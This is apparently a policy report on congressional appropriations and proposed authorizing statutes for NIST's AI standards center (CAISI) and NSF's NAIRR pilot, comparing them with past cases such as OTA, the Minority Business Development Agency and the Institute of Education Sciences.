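A dash marks a figure that is not established. Figures are missing partly because the programs are small, and Congress usually lists sums this small only in committee reports, if it lists them at all.

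### The institute's first two years

Congress gave the AI Safety Institute $10 million for fiscal 2024, according to Frank Lucas, who then chaired the House Science Committee. The president's budget for that year could not have included a request for the institute, because the president sends Congress his budget months before the fiscal year begins, and the Commerce Department did not announce the institute until a month into the year.

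The full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 came with no new instructions on how NIST should divide its research money, so the institute's $10 million depended on NIST's willingness to keep following the previous year's report language.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $51 million for AI across the agency in fiscal 2025 but only $38 million in obligations, or money NIST had legally committed to spend. The roughly $13 million it did not commit is more than the AI safety institute's entire annual budget. The document gives no reason for the gap, but hiring must have been difficult in a year of threatened firings, and NIST filled the equivalent of only 67 full-time jobs out of 81 AI posts.

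NIST kept the unused money because it can carry over funds in its main research account. It expected to commit $70 million to AI in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than Congress provided for that year. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not show how much of the delay occurred at the center. They do suggest that NIST's ability to spend money partly limited its AI work in 2025, and that a larger appropriation would not have helped much.

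### A floor for NIST and a ceiling for CAISI

Fiscal 2026 began with a record-long government shutdown, and Congress did not finish the CJS bill until January. The House passed the compromise version 397 to 28, and the Senate passed it 82 to 15. *FY26 Appropriations*, from the budget-tracking service Federal Budget IQ, quotes the two instructions that affect CAISI. NIST was to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" of that was to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI.

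The words "no less than" required NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, while "up to" allowed it to give CAISI as much as $10 million of that money. NIST could give the center nothing and still comply, as long as it spent the full $55 million on AI elsewhere in the agency.

The agreement set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work, but the advocacy group ARI, which had campaigned for more NIST funding, described it as allotting "up to $55 million".

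Both instructions are in the joint explanatory statement, which is report language, not law. But the fiscal 2026 agreement was stricter than usual. According to Federal Budget IQ, it directed every agency in the bill to follow the statement and barred agencies from cutting a listed program without the appropriations committees' approval. That direction is fully binding only if it appears in the act itself.

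Even the strictest enforcement would protect the floor much better than it would protect CAISI. NIST could give the center $2 million, spend $53 million on other AI projects, and still comply with the wording of both instructions, even if the committees objected that they had intended something else.

Congress may have had a good reason to write "up to". A ceiling lets NIST move money to other AI work if the center cannot hire quickly enough, which was a reasonable worry after 2025. But it also lets the same officials whose freedom the codifying bills were supposed to limit decide how much to spend on the center. Those bills would not solve the problem, because Congress could still write "up to" into the report language for a center established by statute.

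In its budget submission, NIST lists CAISI's existing funding as $11 million, $1 million above the supposed $10 million ceiling. NIST's inflation adjustment was less than 2 percent, too small to explain the difference. NIST may be counting some of its other AI money as part of the center's budget, or it may read the $10 million as a limit only on new work, because it was told to "expand" its efforts. NIST does not say which in the submission.

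The agreement required agencies to give Congress 45 days' notice of layoffs, Federal Budget IQ reported. Neither codifying bill offers this protection. A similar rule would have helped the institute in February 2025, though it might not have covered probationary employees. Congress can thus protect a center's staff through an appropriations agreement without codifying the center, but it would have to renew the protection every year.

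### NAIRR's money and other people's computers

The House and Senate were much closer on funding for NAIRR than on funding for the agency that runs it. For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee wanted $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations Bill Overview, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The Senate committee wanted $30 million, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations Bill Summary, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The final agreement used the Senate's figure.

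The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* reports that the House committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF as a whole and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion. The president had asked for about $3.9 billion, and Congress settled on $8.75 billion. The committees were $2 billion apart on NSF but only $5 million apart on NAIRR, so the pilot seems to have had firmer support than the agency.

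The $30 million is about 7 percent of the $440 million a year in the NAIRR task force's plan, and half of what the task force wanted for the operating organization, not counting computing. NSF's five-year award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center averages $7 million a year. If that comes out of the pilot's $30 million, about $23 million a year remains for everything else.

The $30 million is only NSF's own money for the pilot, and there is no reliable total for what companies and other federal agencies contribute. A company's own valuation of its contribution would be hard to interpret, because an hour of spare computing capacity costs the company far less than the list price.

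These contributions are very unlikely to be worth the roughly $410 million a year needed to match the task force's plan. The task force estimated that serving 1,000 users properly would cost nearly $9 million a year. At that rate, serving the pilot's roughly 900 research teams and educators would cost about $80 million a year if each represented ten people and all of them were still using it. The real figure is probably lower, since many projects have presumably finished.

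NSF also pays for academic supercomputers outside the NAIRR line. For fiscal 2027 it requested $81.5 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, led by the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which is also helping to run NAIRR's operations. A good share of the public money for researchers' computing is therefore outside NAIRR's budget, and NAIRR's managers can use only the time on these machines that NSF and the universities make available.

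### The request for $27 million

The president's fiscal 2027 budget would cut NIST from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Most of the cut would come from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress requested, mainly for their own states and districts, and from ending a program that helps small manufacturers. The budget would also cut funding for basic measurement science, quantum research and biotechnology.

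NIST asked for $27 million for CAISI, up from $11 million, the only program increase in the agency's request. About $11 million of the $16 million increase would go to rapid testing of American and foreign systems for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. The remaining $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values."

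*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, gives the total as $28 million. The officials seem to have credited the center with the full $17 million increase for AI at NIST, though almost $1 million of that is for inflation across all of the agency's AI work. The lower figure is more reliable because it appears in the formal request. It also appears in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026), a briefing paper for a July budget hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science director.

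The request is the clearest evidence that the administration thinks CAISI needs more money, because it would more than double the center's funding while cutting most of the programs around it. By contrast, the administration proposed $3.96 billion for NSF, less than half of what Congress had provided for fiscal 2026.

At that level, NSF expected to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. NAIRR could keep its $30 million and still be less useful, because far fewer of its users would have grants.

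### The House and Senate versions

The House Appropriations Committee approved its CJS bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), in May. The bill would provide $1 billion for NIST's main research account, but $275 million of that is for members' local projects. The paragraph on the account specifies no amount for CAISI or for AI in general. Any amount the committee wants the center to have would therefore appear as an instruction in its report, as in fiscal 2026.

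After subtracting money for local projects, $725 million is left for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the president requested and $119 million less than in fiscal 2026. NIST could still spend $27 million of this on CAISI, but only by cutting its other research at least as deeply as the president proposed. A bigger center would therefore compete for money with programs that also have supporters in Congress.

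The Senate Appropriations Committee was much slower. It had hoped to start on its bills in June, but its *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is dated November 12 and marked as a draft for markup, with a blank June date still on the first page. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republicans, gives totals for NIST and NSF but no figure for CAISI or NAIRR.

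| | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | $1.85 billion | $854 million | $1.30 billion | $1.1 billion |
| NIST's laboratory programs | $844 million | $729 million | $725 million | — |
| NSF, total | $8.75 billion | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |

The House and Senate totals for NIST are hard to compare because the Senate summary does not show how much of its $1.1 billion is for local projects. If none of it is, the Senate would provide more for NIST's own programs than the House, which would provide about $1.03 billion for them.

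The difference between the House and Senate is clearer on NSF, and it matters more to NAIRR. The Senate would keep the agency at about its current level, while the House would cut it by 20 percent. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), from an association of social science organizations, reports that the House committee told NSF to give priority to research on AI and other subjects important to national security. That would help the NAIRR pilot compete for money within a smaller NSF, but it would not guarantee the pilot a specific sum.

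The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also lists AI among the fields the committee wants NIST and NSF to support. Both chambers are enthusiastic about AI in general, but that doesn't determine whether CAISI gets $10 million or $27 million.

### The stopgap in force

CAISI and the NAIRR pilot both started fiscal 2027 on a continuing resolution, which the House cleared on September 1 (Roll Call, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*, 2026). It expires on December 11, five days after this report's cutoff date. At the usual proportional rate, CAISI would receive about $2 million of its annual $10 million for those 72 days, and the NAIRR pilot about $6 million of its $30 million.

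Another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said in November that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills. He expected a stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. If Congress does nothing, federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026.

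The White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next stopgap. Among them, Trapnell mentions defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and wildfires, but not CAISI. Without an exception, the center would probably have to wait for a full appropriation to start the expansion the president requested. A stopgap to March 31 would cover half the fiscal year and leave the decision to the new Congress.

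A delay would set back testing even if Congress then approved all $27 million. NIST's plan already assumed that the new posts would be empty for a quarter of the year, on average, while it hired. If the money arrived in April, few of the new staff would be testing models before the fiscal year ended in September. NIST could carry the unspent money forward, as it did after 2025, but the models it had planned to test would already be in use.

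### What $20 million or $100 million would buy

The $10 million that Congress enacted for CAISI is half the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize, and a tenth of the $100 million that Jay Obernolte proposed and then withdrew in June. NIST's budget request gives some idea of what the larger sums could pay for.

The extra $16 million would create 34 posts, including five for AI research scientists, five for scientists to evaluate models and two for senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Only one is described as a standards post, although the center still had "Standards" in its name. All but three administrative posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. These are good government salaries, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

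Pay and benefits account for about $5 million of the first year's increase. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, equipment, communications and outside services. Dividing the full $16 million increase by 34 posts gives about $470,000 per post. At that rate, $20 million would pay for around 19 more posts than the center has now, and $100 million for nearly 190 more. This is a crude estimate, because a much larger center might spend a higher share of its budget on computing and would struggle to find that many qualified people at these salaries.

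NIST also estimated that with the $16 million increase, it would publish eight rapid reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, compared with four without it. By fiscal 2029 the numbers would be 12 and five. Published reports are a poor measure of the center's work, however. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so much of its testing probably never leads to a public report.

The request is also $7 million more than H.R. 9363 would authorize. The House Science Committee approved the bill's $20 million figure in June, more than two months after the administration asked for $27 million. If the bill became law unchanged, House members could object to the extra $7 million.

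## What a statute has protected when money did not follow

Most sponsors of the CAISI and NAIRR bills want to write the two bodies into law now and decide on funding later. Congress has done the same with other research bodies, and the results have varied a lot, depending mainly on who wanted to eliminate the body.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on the effects of new technologies. Over two decades the office produced about 750 reports and papers, and its budget reached roughly $20 million a year. In 1995, during a drive to shrink the government, Congress ended OTA's funding except for the money needed to close it down in fiscal 1996. But Congress never repealed the 1972 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, so OTA's structure, duties and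 powers remained in the U.S. Code.

Congress could therefore restart OTA with no legislation beyond an appropriation, although it would also have to fill two boards that the law requires. The House tried in 2019 by including $6.0 million for the office in a spending bill, but the final act provided nothing.

Critics in 1995 argued that OTA duplicated work that other organizations could do. Some House Republicans had a similar view of the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Congress later gave much of OTA's work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), rather than reviving OTA, which had its own statute. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a dedicated office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

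OTA is an imperfect comparison for CAISI because it was a congressional agency. No president or cabinet secretary could have closed it, so its statute never had to prevent that. OTA had no protection from the appropriations committees, and neither CAISI bill would give CAISI any.

A dormant statute can still be useful. Congress established the National Space Council, a White House body that coordinates space policy, in 1988. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council stopped work in 1993 and the first Trump administration revived it in 2017. Congress then gave it $2 million a year through fiscal 2025. A council of cabinet members can survive a 24-year break because its members already have other jobs, but a testing center that closed for even a year or two would lose its staff and probably its agreements with AI companies.

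### Four laws that promised NSF more money

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for its semiconductor subsidies, also authorized large funding increases for NSF. The table compares the authorized sums, as listed by the Congressional Research Service, with what Congress provided, including supplemental money.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Share of authorized sum |
|---|---|---|---|
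| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Undecided | — |

Over the first four years, Congress provided about $25 billion less than it had authorized. The president's request for fiscal 2027 is $14.9 billion below the authorized sum for that year.

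Congress had also given the National Science Foundation (NSF) less than it authorized after three earlier laws, in 2002, 2007 and 2010. The 2002 law authorized $9.8 billion for fiscal 2007, but NSF did not receive that much in a year until fiscal 2023. Adjusted for inflation, NSF had only $195 million more in 2025 than in 2003.

NSF's directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships resembles CAISI more closely than NSF as a whole does. NSF used its general powers to set up the directorate in March 2022, and five months later the CHIPS and Science Act wrote it into law. The act authorized $3.35 billion for the directorate for fiscal 2024, but NSF's spending plan allotted it $618 million, or 18 percent of that amount. The directorate survived the change of president. In its fiscal 2026 request, the Trump administration listed it among NSF's "critical activities" while proposing to cut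 the whole agency by more than half. Its statute may have helped, but so did a mission the administration liked, and the two effects are hard to separate. CAISI's survival in 2025 without a statute suggests that the mission matters more.

NIST's funding also fell short of its authorization. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* found that NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science together received nearly $3 billion less than the act authorized for fiscal 2023, with NSF accounting for about $2 billion of the gap. NIST's total later rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, but $663 million of the 2026 figure was for local projects that members of Congress had requested. Without those projects, NIST's budget rose by about 2 percent.

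The CHIPS figures are a poor forecast of funding for a body as small as CAISI, because appropriators who cannot find another $9 billion for NSF may well find $10 million for a testing center. But the figures show that authorizing a large sum does not guarantee that Congress will appropriate it. If the House Science Committee had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, as Jay Obernolte proposed in June, appropriators could still have given it $10 million.

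### The AI bodies that already have a statute

The 2020 law that ordered the plan for NAIRR also created two bodies that appear permanent. The National AI Initiative Office, inside the White House science office (OSTP), is supposed to coordinate federal AI work. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, is supposed to advise the president and the Initiative Office.

Several federal advisory bodies without a statute lost their members or were disbanded in early 2025. In January, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, including its AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). President Trump then ordered agencies to end advisory committees that no law required. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing industry news site, reported that the federal ocean and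 weather agency disbanded its expert panels on space, climate, coasts and fisheries as a result. A president has the power to end such committees, according to The Fulcrum's coverage of the order.

Section 5104 of the 2020 act protected the AI advisory committee from that order by requiring that it exist. In January 2025 the committee approved ten priorities for the new administration, FedScoop reported. It also wanted the government to fully staff and fund the National AI Initiative Office, according to MeriTalk. That request suggests the office was short of staff and money before Trump returned to the presidency.

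It is unclear what the committee has done since then. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in September, still lists both bodies among the ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. But GAO compiled the list largely from laws, orders and charters, so it is good evidence that the bodies existed in law but weak evidence that they were active. OSTP officials declined to meet GAO's staff but sent written comments.

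OSTP could easily let the office shrink to almost nothing. The 2020 act requires OSTP to appoint a director and give the office "sufficient staff", but sets no number, so a director with another job and a few borrowed staff might satisfy the law. Congress normally gives OSTP about $8 million a year without dividing it among activities. In fiscal 2025 that paid for the equivalent of 24 full-time employees for all of OSTP's work.

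The committee may have been dormant since early 2025, with OSTP's leaders coordinating in its place, but the evidence is limited. In January 2026 the House Science Committee was preparing to renew the 2020 act. Its briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), describes coordination of the national AI effort simply as OSTP's job. At least some of the act's duties expire in January 2031, so the two bodies may lose their legal basis then.

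CAISI would be harder to ignore than an advisory committee because the administration wants its tests of Chinese and American models. A future administration might not want them, and the Senate's CAISI bill sets no minimum number of tests. The bill would leave that administration about as much room to neglect the center as the 2020 act left OSTP.

### What a statute gives a court

The Minority Business Development Agency is a better test of whether a law can stop a commerce secretary. Like CAISI, it is part of the Commerce Department and began with executive action. President Nixon created it by order in 1969, and Congress wrote it into law in 2021.

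In March 2025, Trump ordered the agency and several others to shrink to the minimum the law required. The department removed nearly all of the agency's staff. A group of states sued, and in May a federal judge in Rhode Island blocked the dismantling, largely because the agency could no longer carry out the duties Congress had given it. The judge issued a final ruling for the states in November. Congress then provided $50 million for fiscal 2026, although the president had requested only enough to shut the agency down.

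If the commerce secretary tried to close CAISI today, a court would have much weaker grounds to block the closure, because NIST's general statute does not require a separate center. Either CAISI bill would change that. A law can also grant powers that no secretary can create, such as exemptions from federal pay limits or from public records requests. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, made this argument for the Senate bill in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, saying the bill provides "needed authorities for CAISI". These powers would be useful even if the center's budget stayed at $10 million.

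The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that judges can order an agency to take a specific action the law requires, but cannot supervise how well it pursues a broad goal. A duty to appoint a director within three months is specific enough for a court to enforce, but a duty to "support" the testing of AI systems probably isn't.

A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who can show an injury. The states could show that they would lose grants and services if the minority business agency closed. CAISI gives out little money, and companies volunteer for its tests, so it is hard to say who could prove an injury if the tests stopped. A university could more easily sue over NAIRR, because it might lose an award or computing time that its researchers were already using. But a challenge would still be difficult, because NSF's five-year award for running NAIRR depends on available money and NSF's priorities.

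A statute that sets an agency's name does not always keep the agency from using another one. In September 2025, Trump authorized the Defense Department to call itself the Department of War, and it did, although its legal name stayed the same.

### A statute and money, but hardly any staff

The Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, had more legal protection than either CAISI bill would provide, and far more money. Congress created it in the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, which also established a national center for education statistics within the institute and required many studies and data collections. By 2025 Congress was giving the institute about $790 million a year.

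In February 2025, DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, canceled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences. It valued them at $881 million, though the government had already spent some of that. In March, the Education Department laid off most of the institute's staff. Its statistics center went from about 100 employees to three.

Research groups sued, arguing that the institute could no longer do what the law required. In June a federal judge in Washington refused to order the department to restore the work while the case continued. In July the Supreme Court allowed the department's wider layoffs to go ahead, without explaining why.

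The minority business agency did better in court than the education institute. One difference is that the order against the agency was openly meant to eliminate as much of it as possible, while the Education Department said it could meet its legal duties with fewer people. An administration that wanted to weaken CAISI would be wise to take the Education Department's approach. It would not have to cut many jobs, since CAISI's predecessor had only about 30 employees in early 2025.

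NSF, NAIRR's parent agency, has also lost officials whose positions are set by statute. Under the 1950 act that created it, NSF "shall consist of" a National Science Board and a director. The board approves major awards and oversees NSF's policies. On April 25, 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 of its members, according to the House Science Committee, and every seat was still vacant in early July. In January 2025, the White House told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, another statutory body, to resign or be fired, Axios reported.

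These cases are the best evidence against relying on a statute alone. Both CAISI bills would prevent a secretary from abolishing the center, but officials who cannot abolish a body can often achieve nearly the same result by taking away its staff and funding.

The administration wanted to close the entire Education Department, so the education institute had no one above it to protect it. By contrast, the same administration asked Congress in 2026 to more than double CAISI's budget.

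### When the president withholds the money

Impoundment means the executive branch does not spend money Congress has appropriated. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funds must ask Congress, and may hold them for up to 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release the money.

The Trump administration limited spending in several ways in 2025, one of which used an exception in the funding law. Congress had labeled $2.0 billion of the annual Commerce, Justice, Science money as emergency funding, so agencies could spend it only if the president agreed that there was an emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that on March 24 the White House agreed for only $1.441 billion of it. The law made the money available if the president designated "all such amounts", so it was at least doubtful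 that he could designate only some of them.

NSF lost all $234 million that Congress had provided for building major research facilities. That account pays for projects including a large new academic computing facility in Texas. The facility had a strong case on the merits, and the administration requested $201 million for it for the following year, but an accounting label was enough to block the 2025 money.

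In July, Congress agreed to cancel $9 billion in funding at the president's request, including $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. As with OTA, lawmakers left the statute in place, in this case the 1967 law that created the corporation. The corporation still announced within days that it would wind down.

The administration went further in late August, when it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid about a month before the end of the fiscal year. The 45-day period for Congress to consider the request would outlast the funds, so they could expire even if Congress did nothing. GAO considers this tactic illegal. On September 26, the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen, finding that the 1974 act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit. The order was preliminary, but it made appropriated money look less secure, especially for recipients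 who would have to sue for it.

CAISI is less exposed to that tactic because NIST can carry over money in its main research account, so a delay would not make the center's funds expire at the end of September. But NIST could give CAISI very little money without impounding funds, because Congress set no minimum for the center.

Congress gave a clearer instruction for NAIRR, specifying $30 million for the pilot for fiscal 2026. But NSF's research money is available for only two years, so whatever NSF has not committed by the end of September 2027 will expire. A president who wanted to cut the program could try the August tactic again in the summer of 2027, and none of the four bills would prevent it.

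### Money without a current authorization

Congress often funds programs after their authorizations expire. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counts 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that expired before fiscal 2026. Despite the rules against unauthorized spending, Congress provided $494 billion that year for activities covered by 512 of them.

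According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, nearly two-thirds of the $516 billion was for programs whose authorizations had expired more than a decade earlier. The Legal Services Corporation, which pays for civil legal aid for poor people, has had no current authorization since 1980.

The corporation is also one of several statutory bodies that Trump has tried to close but Congress has kept funding. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

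| Body or program | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Services Corporation | $560 million | $540 million | $21 million, to close it |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | $175 million | $175 million | None |
| Minority Business Development Agency | $68.3 million | $50 million | $3.5 million, to close it |
| Marine Mammal Commission | $4.5 million | $4.3 million | $1.5 million, to close it |

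Unlike CAISI, the first two have offices or partners across the country, which gives many members of Congress a local reason to defend them. The Marine Mammal Commission is a more encouraging example for CAISI's supporters, since it is even smaller than CAISI and lost only about 4 percent of its budget. But Congress also provided $30 million for the NAIRR pilot, which has no statute, so the commission's small cut cannot be credited to its statute alone.

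The budget office's totals make small programs look safer than they are. In 2024, 24 laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion appropriated for programs whose authorizations had expired. For 773 of the 1,264 authorizations that had expired by then, the office could not identify any appropriation. Some of those programs may have received money from a larger account, but others had probably ended.

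The 1974 law that created the Legal Services Corporation is still in force, although a separate provision on how much Congress could give it has expired. The House bill for CAISI, H.R. 9363, would end both the center's statute and its authorization of money after five years, so a lapse would leave the center worse off than the Legal Services Corporation.

### The case for authorizing first

The best argument for passing an authorizing law now is that it is harder to get than an appropriation. An authorizing bill needs a willing committee chair, time in both chambers and usually the consent of every senator, whereas Congress considers CAISI's budget every year anyway. Supporters who have the votes for a statute should therefore pass it, even with little or no money, and seek funding later.

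Austin Carson of SeedAI, an AI policy group, called the foundation of American AI leadership "institutional, not just industrial" in a statement that Senator Todd Young's office collected in February. He argued that links between government, companies and researchers would become more valuable over decades. That is plausible, but it assumes that the institution keeps enough staff to maintain those links.

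The Minority Business Development Agency supports the case for authorizing an agency before funding it, because its four-year-old statute gave a judge grounds to stop the Commerce Department from dismantling it. The National Space Council offers weaker support. The Institute of Education Sciences is the most troubling counterexample, and the Office of Technology Assessment shows how long an agency can go unfunded.

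A statute can also help a program compete for funds, because appropriators can justify the money by pointing to a decision Congress has already made. In its fiscal 2026 instructions, the Senate Appropriations Committee set aside $185 million for NSF's quantum research and $50 million for quantum centers, "as authorized" by a 2018 law. But the same committee recommended $30 million for the NAIRR pilot without such a law, so the advantage is modest.

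### Does a small sum become a ceiling?

The opposing argument is that a low figure in the law could hold CAISI back for years. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, with no increase for inflation or the growing number of models to test. The administration has already requested $27 million. House members could object to the extra $7 million, and appropriators who wanted the money for something else could say the authorizing committee had already decided how much the center needed. Sponsors might not get another chance to raise the figure until the law was about to expire.

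Some evidence suggests that naming a sum in an authorization does not stop Congress from later spending more when it wants to. The Congressional Budget Office counted expired authorizations in 2024, and those that named a specific sum added up to $101 billion in their last year in effect. Congress provided $395 billion in 2024 for activities covered by such authorizations, nearly four times as much. Much of the increase is inflation and growth over many years, and an expired figure is no longer formally a limit.

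We can't tell from NSF's history whether a low authorization ceiling holds down funding, because the agency's appropriations never came near the high amounts Congress authorized. A low ceiling would reduce funding mainly by discouraging people from requesting more, and budget records don't show requests that were never made. I expect the effect on CAISI to be real but small, because the House can waive its rule against appropriating more than the authorized amount, and the $20 million ceiling is already twice the center's current budget.

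Congress could avoid the problem by authorizing "such sums as may be necessary". This common formula sets no upper limit, but the House Science Committee's chair objected to an open-ended sum in 2024. The Senate's current bill also avoids the problem because it names no sum for the center, but appropriators would be just as free to provide nothing.
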